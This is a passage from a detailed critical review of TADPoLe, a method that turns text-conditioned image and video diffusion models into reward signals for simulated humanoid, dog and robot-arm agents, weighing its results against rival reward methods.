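- Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward as program code. The code can use the agent's speed, direction and joint positions, which the image-based rewards cannot.
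- ViCLIP-RM, an extension of VLM-RM that encodes eight frames at a time. They used it only for walking.

LIV and Text2Reward were fairly weak baselines. LIV was finetuned on videos of robots at work, not people or dogs, and Text2Reward used GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than current ones.

### Standing and other poses

The ground-truth reward for standing depends on how straight the humanoid's spine is. It is at most 1 per step, so a perfect run would score 300. Averaged over five seeds, agents scored 254 with TADPoLe, 247 with VLM-RM and 288 with the ground-truth reward. With LIV and Text2Reward they scored about 11, so they hardly stood.

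The 7-point gap between TADPoLe and VLM-RM is smaller than its standard error of about 8.5. These results are therefore not evidence that either method teaches standing better, even though Luo and colleagues had tuned TADPoLe's weights partly on this task.

The other poses have no ground-truth reward, so 25 people judged them. Luo and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The participants had no special training. For each agent, they watched a video and decided whether it matched the prompt well enough. The table gives the share who said yes:

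| Prompt | TADPoLe | VLM-RM | LIV | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 60% | 52% | 28% | 4% |
| "a person doing splits" | 84% | 64% | 88% | 0% |
| "a person kneeling" | 64% | 48% | 4% | 0% |
| "a dog standing" | 84% | 16% | 0% | 40% |

Luo and colleagues show only ticks and crosses in their main results, with a tick for a majority of votes and a cross otherwise. TADPoLe has four ticks, VLM-RM two, LIV one and Text2Reward none. This format makes some differences look larger than they are. For example, VLM-RM has a tick for the lotus position, with 13 of 25 votes, and a cross for kneeling, with 12.

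TADPoLe is the only method with a majority on every prompt, but two of its majorities are small, with 15 of 25 votes for the lotus position and 16 for kneeling. If the wider public were evenly split, 23 per cent of samples of 25 people would still show a majority of 16 or more in either direction. The results for the splits and the standing dog are much clearer, with 21 votes each.

LIV's success with the splits is surprising, because it failed on every other prompt. Perhaps the splits are an easy pose for any method, because a humanoid that collapses with its legs apart already looks as if it is doing them.

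VLM-RM did worse here than in its original tests. Rocamonde and colleagues reported a 100 per cent success rate for kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, whereas between 48 and 64 per cent of these participants accepted the results. The raters and the training were both different. Luo and colleagues ran VLM-RM with TD-MPC in their own version of the environment. A fairer comparison would also include VLM-RM in the setting its developers designed it for.

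Each method had only one video per prompt, which creates more uncertainty than the number of voters. All 25 people judged the same agent, so more voters would give a more precise verdict on that agent but would not show what an agent trained with another seed would learn. Luo and colleagues did not cherry-pick the videos, but a single training run is weak evidence for a method whose results vary between seeds.

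During training with the prompt "a person kneeling", the humanoid first learned to kneel on all fours and ended up on one knee. This suggests that the reward kept increasing as the pose improved, at least in that run.

Luo and colleagues themselves judged the humanoids trained to put their hands on their hips or above their heads, and left them out of the vote. They don't report how VLM-RM does with the same prompts, although Rocamonde and colleagues had some success with the hands-on-hips pose.

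### Preferences for natural-looking behaviour

Participants also watched pairs of videos and chose the more natural one. TADPoLe competed against VLM-RM for poses and against ViCLIP-RM for walking. Luo and colleagues publish percentages, and the vote counts below are the ones that fit them. The percentages for poses fit 24 votes rather than 25, so one answer seems to be missing. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no preference:

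| Prompt | Preferred TADPoLe | Votes | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog standing" | 87.5% | 21 of 24 | 0.03% |
| "a person walking" | 84.0% | 21 of 25 | 0.1% |
| "a dog walking" | 76.0% | 19 of 25 | 1.5% |
| "a person kneeling" | 70.8% | 17 of 24 | 6% |
| "a person in lotus position" | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 31% |
| "a person doing splits" | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 31% |

The results for the lotus position and the splits are compatible with chance. Those for the standing dog and the walking person are not.

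However, TADPoLe won most clearly against agents that had performed badly. Only 4 of 25 people accepted VLM-RM's dog as standing. ViCLIP-RM's humanoid walked sideways with a lopsided posture, and its dog stayed in one pose. Participants may have preferred TADPoLe's videos because they showed the right behaviour, whether or not the movement looked natural. For the lotus position and the splits, most people accepted both agents and had no clear preference between them.

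Luo and colleagues added the reconstruction term to make behaviour more natural, but the votes also can't show whether it does. Testing this would require comparing agents trained with and without the term.

### Walking

For walking, Luo and colleagues used Video-TADPoLe. The table gives the ground-truth scores:

| Reward used in training | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | 275 | 280 |
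| Video-TADPoLe | 146 | 60 |
| ViCLIP-RM | 26 | 15 |
| Text2Reward | 3 | 63 |
| LIV | 1 | 17 |

In the suite's public code, the walking reward is a posture score multiplied by a speed factor. When the agent stops, this factor falls only to 1/6 for the humanoid and 1/5 for the dog, so standing perfectly still for 300 steps would earn about 50 points for the humanoid and 60 for the dog.

The humanoid scored 146, well above 50, so it learned to move. It scored 120 points higher than it did with ViCLIP-RM, a gap more than four times the standard error of the difference. Two advantages for Video-TADPoLe may account for part of this gap. Luo and colleagues reported Video-TADPoLe's best result from four window sizes, while ViCLIP-RM always used eight frames, and Humanoid walking was one of the two tasks on which they tuned the weights.

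The dog's score is harder to interpret, because it could have earned 60 points by stepping unsteadily or by standing still. Luo and colleagues write that the dog appears to take steps, and most participants accepted the video as "a dog walking". The dog trained with Text2Reward scored slightly higher, at 63, but most participants rejected its video. The case for TADPoLe on this task therefore depends on how the dog looks rather than its score.

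ViCLIP-RM's humanoid also scored poorly, averaging only 26 points, but most participants accepted it as "a person walking". The standard deviation of 40 would fit one run that scored about 100 and four that scored close to zero. If participants saw a video of the successful run, that could explain the vote. Luo and colleagues do not publish the exact vote shares for walking.

During training, the diffusion reward and the ground-truth reward rose together for both the humanoid and the dog. This is reassuring, because an agent that exploited errors in the diffusion reward could increase it without walking better. However, the curves are averages over five seeds, so exploitation in a single run might not show.

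### Agents that stand still

Agents trained with the competing rewards commonly failed by standing still. In the July 2024 preprint, Luo and colleagues report that on the walking tasks with VLM-RM, the humanoid stayed upright but hardly moved, and the dog held a pose. This is expected of VLM-RM, which scores one frame at a time, but the dog also held a pose when trained with ViCLIP-RM, which used eight frames.

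Luo and colleagues warn that TADPoLe can also fail this way when the noun dominates the reward, but they do not say for which prompts or how often.

The plots for "a person walking" suggest that little of the diffusion reward may depend on walking. Its scale runs from about 160 to 240 points per run, while the ground-truth reward's runs from 0 to 200. The humanoid therefore received more than half of its final diffusion reward at the start of training, before it could stand or walk. Standing still probably gets more than that, which leaves only a modest gain for walking.

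A user could test how much the verb matters by scoring the same standing humanoid with the prompts "a person walking", "a person standing" and "a person". If the three scores were close, the verb would contribute little. The test needs no training, so a user could run it for any new prompt before training an agent on that prompt for 2 million steps.

The camera can also limit what the agent learns. TADPoLe scores one view, so an arm behind the body cannot affect the reward. Luo and colleagues suggest using several cameras at once in future work.

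### Robot-arm tasks

In Meta-World, Luo and colleagues replaced each task's hand-written dense reward with the diffusion reward plus the sparse success signal. They doubled the success signal so that completing the task was worth more than a high diffusion reward.

"Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning" trained agents with ten seeds per task and tested each agent in 30 runs. On the ten tasks in the main part of the paper, TADPoLe averaged a 50.6 per cent success rate, compared with 25.0 per cent for VLM-RM. Both methods included the sparse signal.

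The appendix adds two more tasks and a third set of agents, which received only the sparse signal:

| Task | Sparse signal only | With VLM-RM | With TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Door Close | 99.7 | 79.7 | 100 |
| Drawer Open | 74.7 | 10.0 | 45.3 |
| Drawer Close | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Window Open | 94.3 | 9.7 | 74.0 |
| Window Close | 93.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Coffee Push | 46.3 | 4.0 | 18.6 |
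| Button Press | 86.7 | 30.0 | 73.0 |
| Soccer | 12.7 | 5.3 | 25.0 |
| Lever Pull | 0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Peg Insert Side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf Place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all twelve | 50.6 | 20.8 | 42.2 |
| Average of the first ten | 60.7 | 25.0 | 50.6 |

Adding TADPoLe's diffusion reward to the sparse signal lowered performance by about 10 percentage points on the ten main tasks and 8 on all twelve. The main results don't show this because they include only VLM-RM and TADPoLe.

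The losses were largest for Window Close, at 63 points, and Drawer Open, at 29. For Window Close and Coffee Push, the loss was more than three times its standard error. Individually, the losses on Drawer Open, Window Open and Button Press could be due to chance, but they were all in the same direction.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse signal has the higher average, but argue that TADPoLe is the better of the two text-based rewards because VLM-RM lowers success much more. They add that agents trained with TADPoLe solve more tasks than those trained with either alternative, and are the only ones that can open the door.

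The first part of this reply is well supported, since TADPoLe did much better than VLM-RM on most tasks. The count of solved tasks is less convincing, because TADPoLe had some success on nine tasks and the other two methods had some on eight each. If some success counts as solving a task, VLM-RM is the only method that can pull the lever.

The door-opening result is the strongest evidence for TADPoLe. A dense reward could guide an agent towards opening the door, whereas the sparse signal can't help until the agent opens it by accident. If four of ten runs succeeded with TADPoLe and none did with the sparse signal, a standard test gives a 9 per cent probability of a difference this large by chance, so more runs would be useful.

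The diffusion reward may have hurt performance on other tasks because the agent receives it at every step, whether or not the task is complete. An agent that collects a steady reward by keeping the arm near the window may discover the larger reward for success later or not at all.

Two controls would show what the diffusion reward contributes in Meta-World. One is to train agents without the sparse signal. Luo and colleagues report no such runs, so there is no evidence that the diffusion reward alone can teach the arm any of these tasks. The other is to keep the sparse signal but use a wrong prompt, such as "closing a window" for Door Open. If the agent still opened the door as often as with the correct prompt, its success would not depend on the text.

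In their 2025 study, Luo and colleagues tried nine of these tasks with the unadapted video model AnimateDiff. None of the three runs on Door Open succeeded, so the earlier success on that task did not carry over to the video version. The average success rate was 39.8 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the image version on the same tasks. The video model, the window and the number of seeds all differed from the 2024 experiments, so these results do not overturn them.

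### Tests by other groups

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used TADPoLe as a baseline for their method, GenReward, in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*. GenReward generates a video of the finished task and rewards the agent for behaving like the video and approaching its goal. They chose five Meta-World tasks of medium or high difficulty, such as moving an object from one bin to another, and trained the agents with DreamerV3 instead of TD-MPC.

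TADPoLe did worse than the other three baselines, which were the tasks' own dense reward, Diffusion Reward and RoboCLIP. RoboCLIP uses a vision-language model to compare a whole run with a description or a demonstration video. In the bin task, the arm trained with TADPoLe did not touch the object.

This is evidence from an independent group that TADPoLe doesn't work well on harder manipulation tasks. But Wang and colleagues were promoting their own method, GenReward. They show TADPoLe's results only as curves, and they list settings for GenReward but not for TADPoLe. GenReward's agents also received the task's own reward, and it is unclear whether TADPoLe's did. The two studies share only one task, Shelf Place, which TADPoLe had already failed in the original experiments.

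*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did not test TADPoLe, but it used seven of the same Meta-World tasks as Luo and colleagues. Its agents learned from camera images with a different algorithm. With only the sparse signal, they learned to close the door but had great difficulty opening it, much as in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Adding Diffusion Reward enabled them to open it. TADPoLe is therefore not the only dense reward that can help with opening the door, although Diffusion Reward, unlike TADPoLe, needs expert videos.

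Chen and colleagues also tested eight tasks without the sparse signal. RoboCLIP failed on almost all of them, and VIPER and Diffusion Reward failed on most. Their own method still did well. It generates a video of the whole task from the first frame and a description, then rewards the agent for following that video. They had trained the video model on 30 expert videos per task from each of three cameras. These results show that a learned reward can depend heavily on the sparse signal, which makes the missing experiment with TADPoLe alone more important.

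*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), a more recent comparison of reward models on robot tasks, includes a control that combines the sparse signal with an exploration bonus and uses no learned reward. Such a control would be useful for Door Open, because if the bonus alone led the arm to the door, TADPoLe's advantage there might come from making the agent try more actions rather than from the prompt.

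Research on humanoids that follow text has largely used other methods. According to *ADAPT* (2026), recent progress in whole-body control comes mostly from recordings of human motion, which researchers transfer to the robot's body and use to train it. *SCRIPT* (2026) first trains a policy to imitate expert data and then improves it with rewards for matching the text and moving plausibly. A single policy can then follow many sentences. TADPoLe needs no motion data, but it trains a new agent for every prompt.

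Methods that use motion data can also lose the details of a prompt. The earlier policies that *SCRIPT* compares with its own often learned only the general type of action. When asked to walk clockwise, for example, they walked but ignored the direction. *SCRIPT* addresses this by giving its policy features for each word as well as a summary of the whole sentence. A TADPoLe agent does not receive such features.

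## Simulated images and adapted video models

Stable Diffusion and AnimateDiff were trained on pictures and videos from the internet, which look different from a simulator's images. A simulated humanoid, for example, is a set of smooth solid shapes with no skin, clothes or face. This mismatch between training images and new images is called a domain gap, and it means that a large denoising error may come from the rendering rather than the agent's behaviour.

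The reconstruction term subtracts errors that are the same with and without the prompt, but not errors that the prompt causes. Given "a person walking", the network may predict skin and cloth where the frame shows plain surfaces. This would widen the gap between c and u whatever the pose, and symlog would then compress the differences between poses, as it does when the noun dominates the reward.

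### How much accuracy a domain gap can cost

Jeong and colleagues measured the effect on diffusion classifiers. They generated images from the same prompts with three versions of Stable Diffusion, and three people removed the images that did not match their prompts. Each version then had to pick the right prompt for each image from a set that also included wrong ones. Accuracy fell when a version classified images made by another version. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy fell the most, by up to 38 percentage points for prompts with two objects and by between 33 and 40 points for colours and positions. The figure for positions is uncertain, because only 25 of the 800 position images from the two older versions passed the check.

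Version 3 Medium is also the best of the three at generating what a prompt describes, so a model that is better at generating images is not necessarily better at evaluating unfamiliar ones. Performance fell less for the older versions, which are closer to the models in TADPoLe. But a simulator's frames probably differ more from photographs than these three models' images differ from one another.

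Luo and colleagues take their 2024 Meta-World results as a sign that the reward works even on synthetic-looking images. This is weak evidence, because those agents also received the sparse success signal and did worse on average than agents that received only that signal.

### Changing the picture

One way to narrow the gap is to make the agent's frames look more like the training images. The grass and sky in the humanoid and dog environments are a simple example.

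*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more thorough method, XIPER. It extends VIPER, which rewards an agent when a model trained on expert videos assigns a high likelihood to the agent's next frame. In the paper's tests, the agent is grey while the experts are orange, or it has a thicker body than they do. XIPER uses a translation network to redraw the agent's frames in the experts' style, then scores the redrawn frames. The network learns from random behaviour in both styles and needs no matched pairs of frames.

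Yang and colleagues tested XIPER on 11 simulated tasks with three runs each. It earned higher returns than VIPER and two other methods on most tasks, which suggests that even a change of colour can harm a learned reward. Like VIPER, XIPER needs expert videos and does not accept a text prompt. A similar network could redraw simulated frames as photographs for TADPoLe, but it might correct an odd pose as well as the texture.

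### Changing the model

In their 2025 study, Luo and colleagues instead adapted AnimateDiff to the simulator and compared four methods:

- Direct finetuning continues AnimateDiff's training on captioned videos from the simulator. It changes the motion module and leaves the image layers as they are. With few videos, the model may forget what it learned from the internet.
- Subject customisation uses a technique called DreamBooth to teach Stable Diffusion what the agent looks like. It needs 20 still images, with captions of the form "a photo of D robot arm", where D stands for a rare word that comes to mean this particular arm. The customised image layers then go into AnimateDiff with the original motion module, so the model sees no simulated movement during adaptation.
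- Probabilistic adaptation leaves AnimateDiff unchanged. It trains a separate video model of about 109 million parameters on the simulator videos, and adds AnimateDiff's noise prediction to the small model's.
- Inverse probabilistic adaptation uses the same two models but gives AnimateDiff the leading role.

Only the last two methods keep the whole large model frozen. All except subject customisation need demonstrations, so they are no longer zero-shot. The Meta-World experiments used 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks, and the walking experiments used 20 demonstrations.

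Inverse probabilistic adaptation combines three predictions of the source noise:

combined prediction = u_large + α · (c_large + γ · c_small − u_large)

As before, c and u are the predictions with and without the prompt. The guidance scale is α, and γ sets the influence of the small model. If γ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary guidance with AnimateDiff alone. Swapping "large" and "small" everywhere gives the formula for probabilistic adaptation.

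When they generated videos, Luo and colleagues set α to 2.5 for both methods and γ to 0.5 for the inverse one. The combined prediction is then

2.5 · c_large + 1.25 · c_small − 1.5 · u_large

For probabilistic adaptation, they set γ to 0.1, which gives 2.5 · c_small + 0.25 · c_large − 1.5 · u_small. The small model's terms have the largest weights in this version, so its mistakes matter more.

In the inverse version of the formula, the three weights add up to 2.25, so if all three predictions equalled the source noise, the result would be 2.25 times that noise, giving a large error in the reward's reconstruction term. Luo and colleagues do not explain how they rescale the combined prediction, or which combinations replace c and u in the reward's two terms. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to work this out from their code.

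### Results on robot-arm tasks

Luo and colleagues trained agents on nine Meta-World tasks, with three seeds per task. Seven of the nine tasks do not appear in the adaptation videos. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Other four" is the average for Drawer Open, Coffee Push, Soccer and Button Press.

| Video model | Door Close | Door Open | Window Close | Window Open | Drawer Close | Other four | All nine |
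|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted AnimateDiff | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 98.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 |
| Small model only | 100 | 31.1 | 0 | 33.3 | 74.4 | 8.3 | 30.2 |
| Direct finetuning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 95.6 | 8.9 | 31.0 |
| Subject customisation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 8.9 | 44.0 |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 95.6 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 40.2 |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 97.8 | 65.6 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100 | 38.4 | 68.3 |

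Inverse adaptation has the highest average and is the only method with some success on every task. Its lead of 28.5 points over the unadapted model is at least about 2.5 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With three seeds, the differences among the unadapted model, subject customisation and probabilistic adaptation are too small to rank them.

The result also held with a second video model, AnimateLCM. Inverse adaptation raised its average from 37.5 to 65.2 per cent, and the agent opened the door in all three runs. But the two experiments are not fully independent, because they cover the same tasks and each adds a small model trained on simulator videos.

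Luo and colleagues suggest that the small model is unreliable on prompts that were not in its training data, and that the inverse method works better because it relies more on AnimateDiff to handle the text. This is consistent with the results on the other four tasks, where probabilistic adaptation almost always failed.

The study does not compare these rewards with the sparse success signal alone. In the 2024 experiments, agents that received only this signal averaged 67.4 per cent on the same nine tasks over ten seeds, almost the same as inverse adaptation. The 2025 study follows the earlier set-up, which added the sparse signal to the diffusion reward, but does not state whether its agents also received the signal. If they did, even the best adapted reward may have added almost nothing to the average score, though it may have changed which tasks the agents learned. Two of the three inverse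 runs seem to have opened the door, which agents with only the sparse signal never did. On the other four tasks, agents with only the sparse signal did better, averaging 55 per cent against 38.

Luo and colleagues also adapted the models with poor demonstrations, from an agent that took the expert's action only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise acted at random. The success rate of inverse adaptation stayed about the same, while that of probabilistic adaptation fell. They tested this only for visual planning, where the agent follows a generated video, so it is unknown whether models adapted this way would also give useful rewards.

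### Results on walking

The walking results put the methods in a different order. Each score is the average ground-truth return over five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Video model | Humanoid | Dog | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted AnimateDiff | 145.8 (48.2) | 60.2 (8.8) | 103 |
| Small model only | 2.4 (0.3) | 76.2 (29.5) | 39 |
| Direct finetuning | 111.5 (106.4) | 44.6 (44.3) | 78 |
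| Subject customisation | 174.7 (42.7) | 117.9 (49.7) | 146 |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 1.8 (0.2) | 11.3 (0.9) | 7 |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 92.6 (51.1) | 88.7 (9.0) | 91 |

Subject customisation did best for both bodies, although it used only still images. For the dog, its gain over the unadapted model is 2.6 times the standard error, and the score is well above the 60 points that a dog could earn by standing still. For the humanoid, the gain is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

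If the gain for the dog is real, much of the domain gap is in the dog's appearance rather than its motion. AnimateDiff's motion module, which was trained on ordinary videos, would then work better once the image layers recognise the simulated dog.

No method was best on both sets of tasks. Inverse adaptation was best on Meta-World but lowered the average for walking, because results for the humanoid fell more than results for the dog improved. The small model had learned almost nothing useful about humanoid walking, and mixing in its predictions seems to have made AnimateDiff's reward worse.

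Direct finetuning lowered the average from 103 to 78. Luo and colleagues correctly describe this as a decrease in the main text, but call it a marginal improvement over the unadapted model in the caption to these results. The large standard deviation for the humanoid suggests that it walked well in some finetuned runs and hardly moved in others. Luo and colleagues still judged finetuning the best method for new prompts such as "a dog jumping", which have no ground-truth reward.

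The comparison with the unadapted model does not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the context window changed for the dog and the prompts may have changed too. In 2024 the humanoid's prompt was "a person walking", while the 2025 study lists "humanoid" and "action figure" in place of "person". "Action figure" describes the simulated body better, so the new wording could have narrowed the domain gap without any training. Running the unadapted model with the new prompts and window would show how much of the gain comes from adaptation.

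### Scoring frames without generating them well

A model that generates poor videos of an environment may still score frames from it well. When the model generates a video from pure noise, it builds the whole scene over many denoising steps, and early mistakes can spoil the rest. Scoring an agent is easier because the simulator has already drawn the frames. Even at noise level 700, a trace of the scene remains under the noise, and the model predicts the noise only once.

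Luo and colleagues tested this with continued denoising, the procedure behind the earlier button example. They added noise to a video at level 700 and denoised it completely in ten steps, using the text prompt. They compared the results with real simulator videos using Fréchet video distance (FVD), where lower is better. FVD measures how much two sets of videos differ in the features a recognition network extracts from them.

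The table gives FVD for Meta-World tasks that were not in the adaptation videos, next to the success rates of the agents:

| Video model | FVD from pure noise | FVD from noisy frames | Agents' success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted AnimateDiff | 4,470 | 2,643 | 39.8 |
| Small model only | 3,081 | 610 | 30.2 |
| Direct finetuning | 915 | 979 | 31.0 |
| Subject customisation | 2,316 | 1,712 | 44.0 |
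| Probabilistic adaptation | 1,238 | 631 | 40.2 |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 1,250 | 682 | 68.3 |

The difference is clearest for the small model, which generates poor videos from pure noise. When it starts from noisy frames instead, its FVD falls to a fifth and is the best of the six. The finetuned model generates the best videos from pure noise but does not improve when it starts from noisy frames.

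FVD measures whether the restored videos look like the simulator, whereas a reward has to separate good behaviour from bad. A model that restored a failed attempt as faithfully as a successful one could have an excellent FVD and still be useless as a reward. Luo and colleagues take the inverse method's low FVD as support for their reward, but the other rows do not support this, since the small model has the best FVD from noisy frames and the lowest success rate.

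Visual planning depends more directly on generation, because a separate network has to infer the agent's actions from the generated frames. The unadapted model reached 22.2 per cent on the nine tasks as a planner, compared with 39.8 per cent as a reward. Subject customisation produced no useful plans, although it was the second-best reward. Part of the advantage of rewards over planning may come from reinforcement learning itself, since an agent in training can try again after a failure.

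### Rewarding resemblance to a generated video

TeViR and GenReward, two methods from the previous section, reward the agent for resembling a generated video of the task. They add no noise to the agent's frames, so they avoid the random draws in TADPoLe's reward. However, the generated video has to show the task correctly.

TeViR, the method of Chen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. At the start of a run, the video model generates a sequence of eight frames, each of which combines the views from three cameras.
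2. After each action, an encoder turns the agent's current views into vectors. The program compares them with the generated frames that the agent has reached so far and finds the closest one.
3. The agent earns the similarity to that frame, plus 0.125 times the frame's position in the sequence. It earns a further point if its current view is close enough to the final frame.
4. When the agent's view is similar enough to the furthest frame it has reached, the next frame becomes available. This keeps the agent from skipping a step, such as grasping the handle before pulling the door.
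5. A bonus for unfamiliar states encourages exploration.

Chen and colleagues trained TeViR's video model on expert footage from the same environment, so the domain gap was small. They also set the similarity threshold and each camera's weight separately for each task. TeViR therefore needs far more preparation for a new task than TADPoLe, which needs only a prompt.

The TeViR paper reports that its method raised the average success rate by 49.1 per cent on Meta-World and by 29.0 per cent on two tasks with a real robot arm, both without rewards from the environment. However, the version of TeViR used on the real robot did include such a reward, in the form of a success signal. It reached a success rate of 100 per cent on both tasks, compared with 65 and 90 per cent for the success signal alone. The average therefore rose from 77.5 to 100 per cent, a gain of 22.5 percentage points, or 29.0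 per cent in relative terms. People also intervened during training, to a similar extent with both rewards.

To test how much TeViR depends on good videos, Chen and colleagues replaced one of the eight generated frames with a wrong or misplaced one. TeViR's success rate fell from 96.7 to 56.7 per cent on closing a window and from 100 to 86.7 per cent on pressing a handle. On the same tasks, the success rate of UniPi, a planner that turns the generated video directly into actions, fell to 10 and 40 per cent. An agent that learns from a flawed video can partly make up for the video's errors by exploring, but they still lower its success rate a lot.

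GenReward, from Wang and colleagues, starts from a much larger model, the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX. In the main experiments, they finetuned it on videos of real robots handling objects, which took seven days on 16 A100 GPUs. The goal videos therefore come from a different domain than the agent's frames. For a task where a simulated arm has to pick up a puck, one goal video shows a robot picking up a blue fork.

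GenReward adds two rewards to the environment's own. Every 128 steps, the program takes 16 frames from the agent's run and 16 from the goal video, encodes both sets with CogVideoX's encoder and computes their cosine similarity. CLIP also selects the frame of the goal video that best matches the text, and another network estimates how likely the agent is to reach that state after its current action. The total is

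reward = 0.01 · video similarity + 0.00001 · goal estimate + environment reward

When the environment reward was the hand-written dense reward, GenReward raised the average return from 193 to 582 for taking an object out of a hole, from 398 to 822 for moving an object between bins, and from 154 to 814 for placing an object on a shelf.

The published weights make these gains hard to explain. Runs last 256 steps, so the program adds the video similarity only twice, for a total of at most 0.02 in a run where the agent earns several hundred points. Yet Wang and colleagues report that performance drops without it. Either their program scales the rewards differently than the formula does, or something else accounts for part of the improvement.

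Goal videos can help even when their quality is poor. On a pick-and-place task, Wang and colleagues got a return of 454 with the dense reward alone, 574 with generated videos in which objects jumped from place to place, and 796 with normal generated videos. On a simulated walking task, real and generated videos gave almost the same return, 784 and 782 respectively.

Wang and colleagues also tried GenReward without finetuning the video model, on tasks similar to those of the humanoid and the dog. It raised the return from 640 to 782 for a simple walking body, and from 646 to 821 for a hopping body that has to stand. This version needs no demonstrations, but its agents still learn from the environment's own reward. The results therefore show that a generated video can improve a hand-written reward, but not whether it could replace one for a behaviour such as kneeling.
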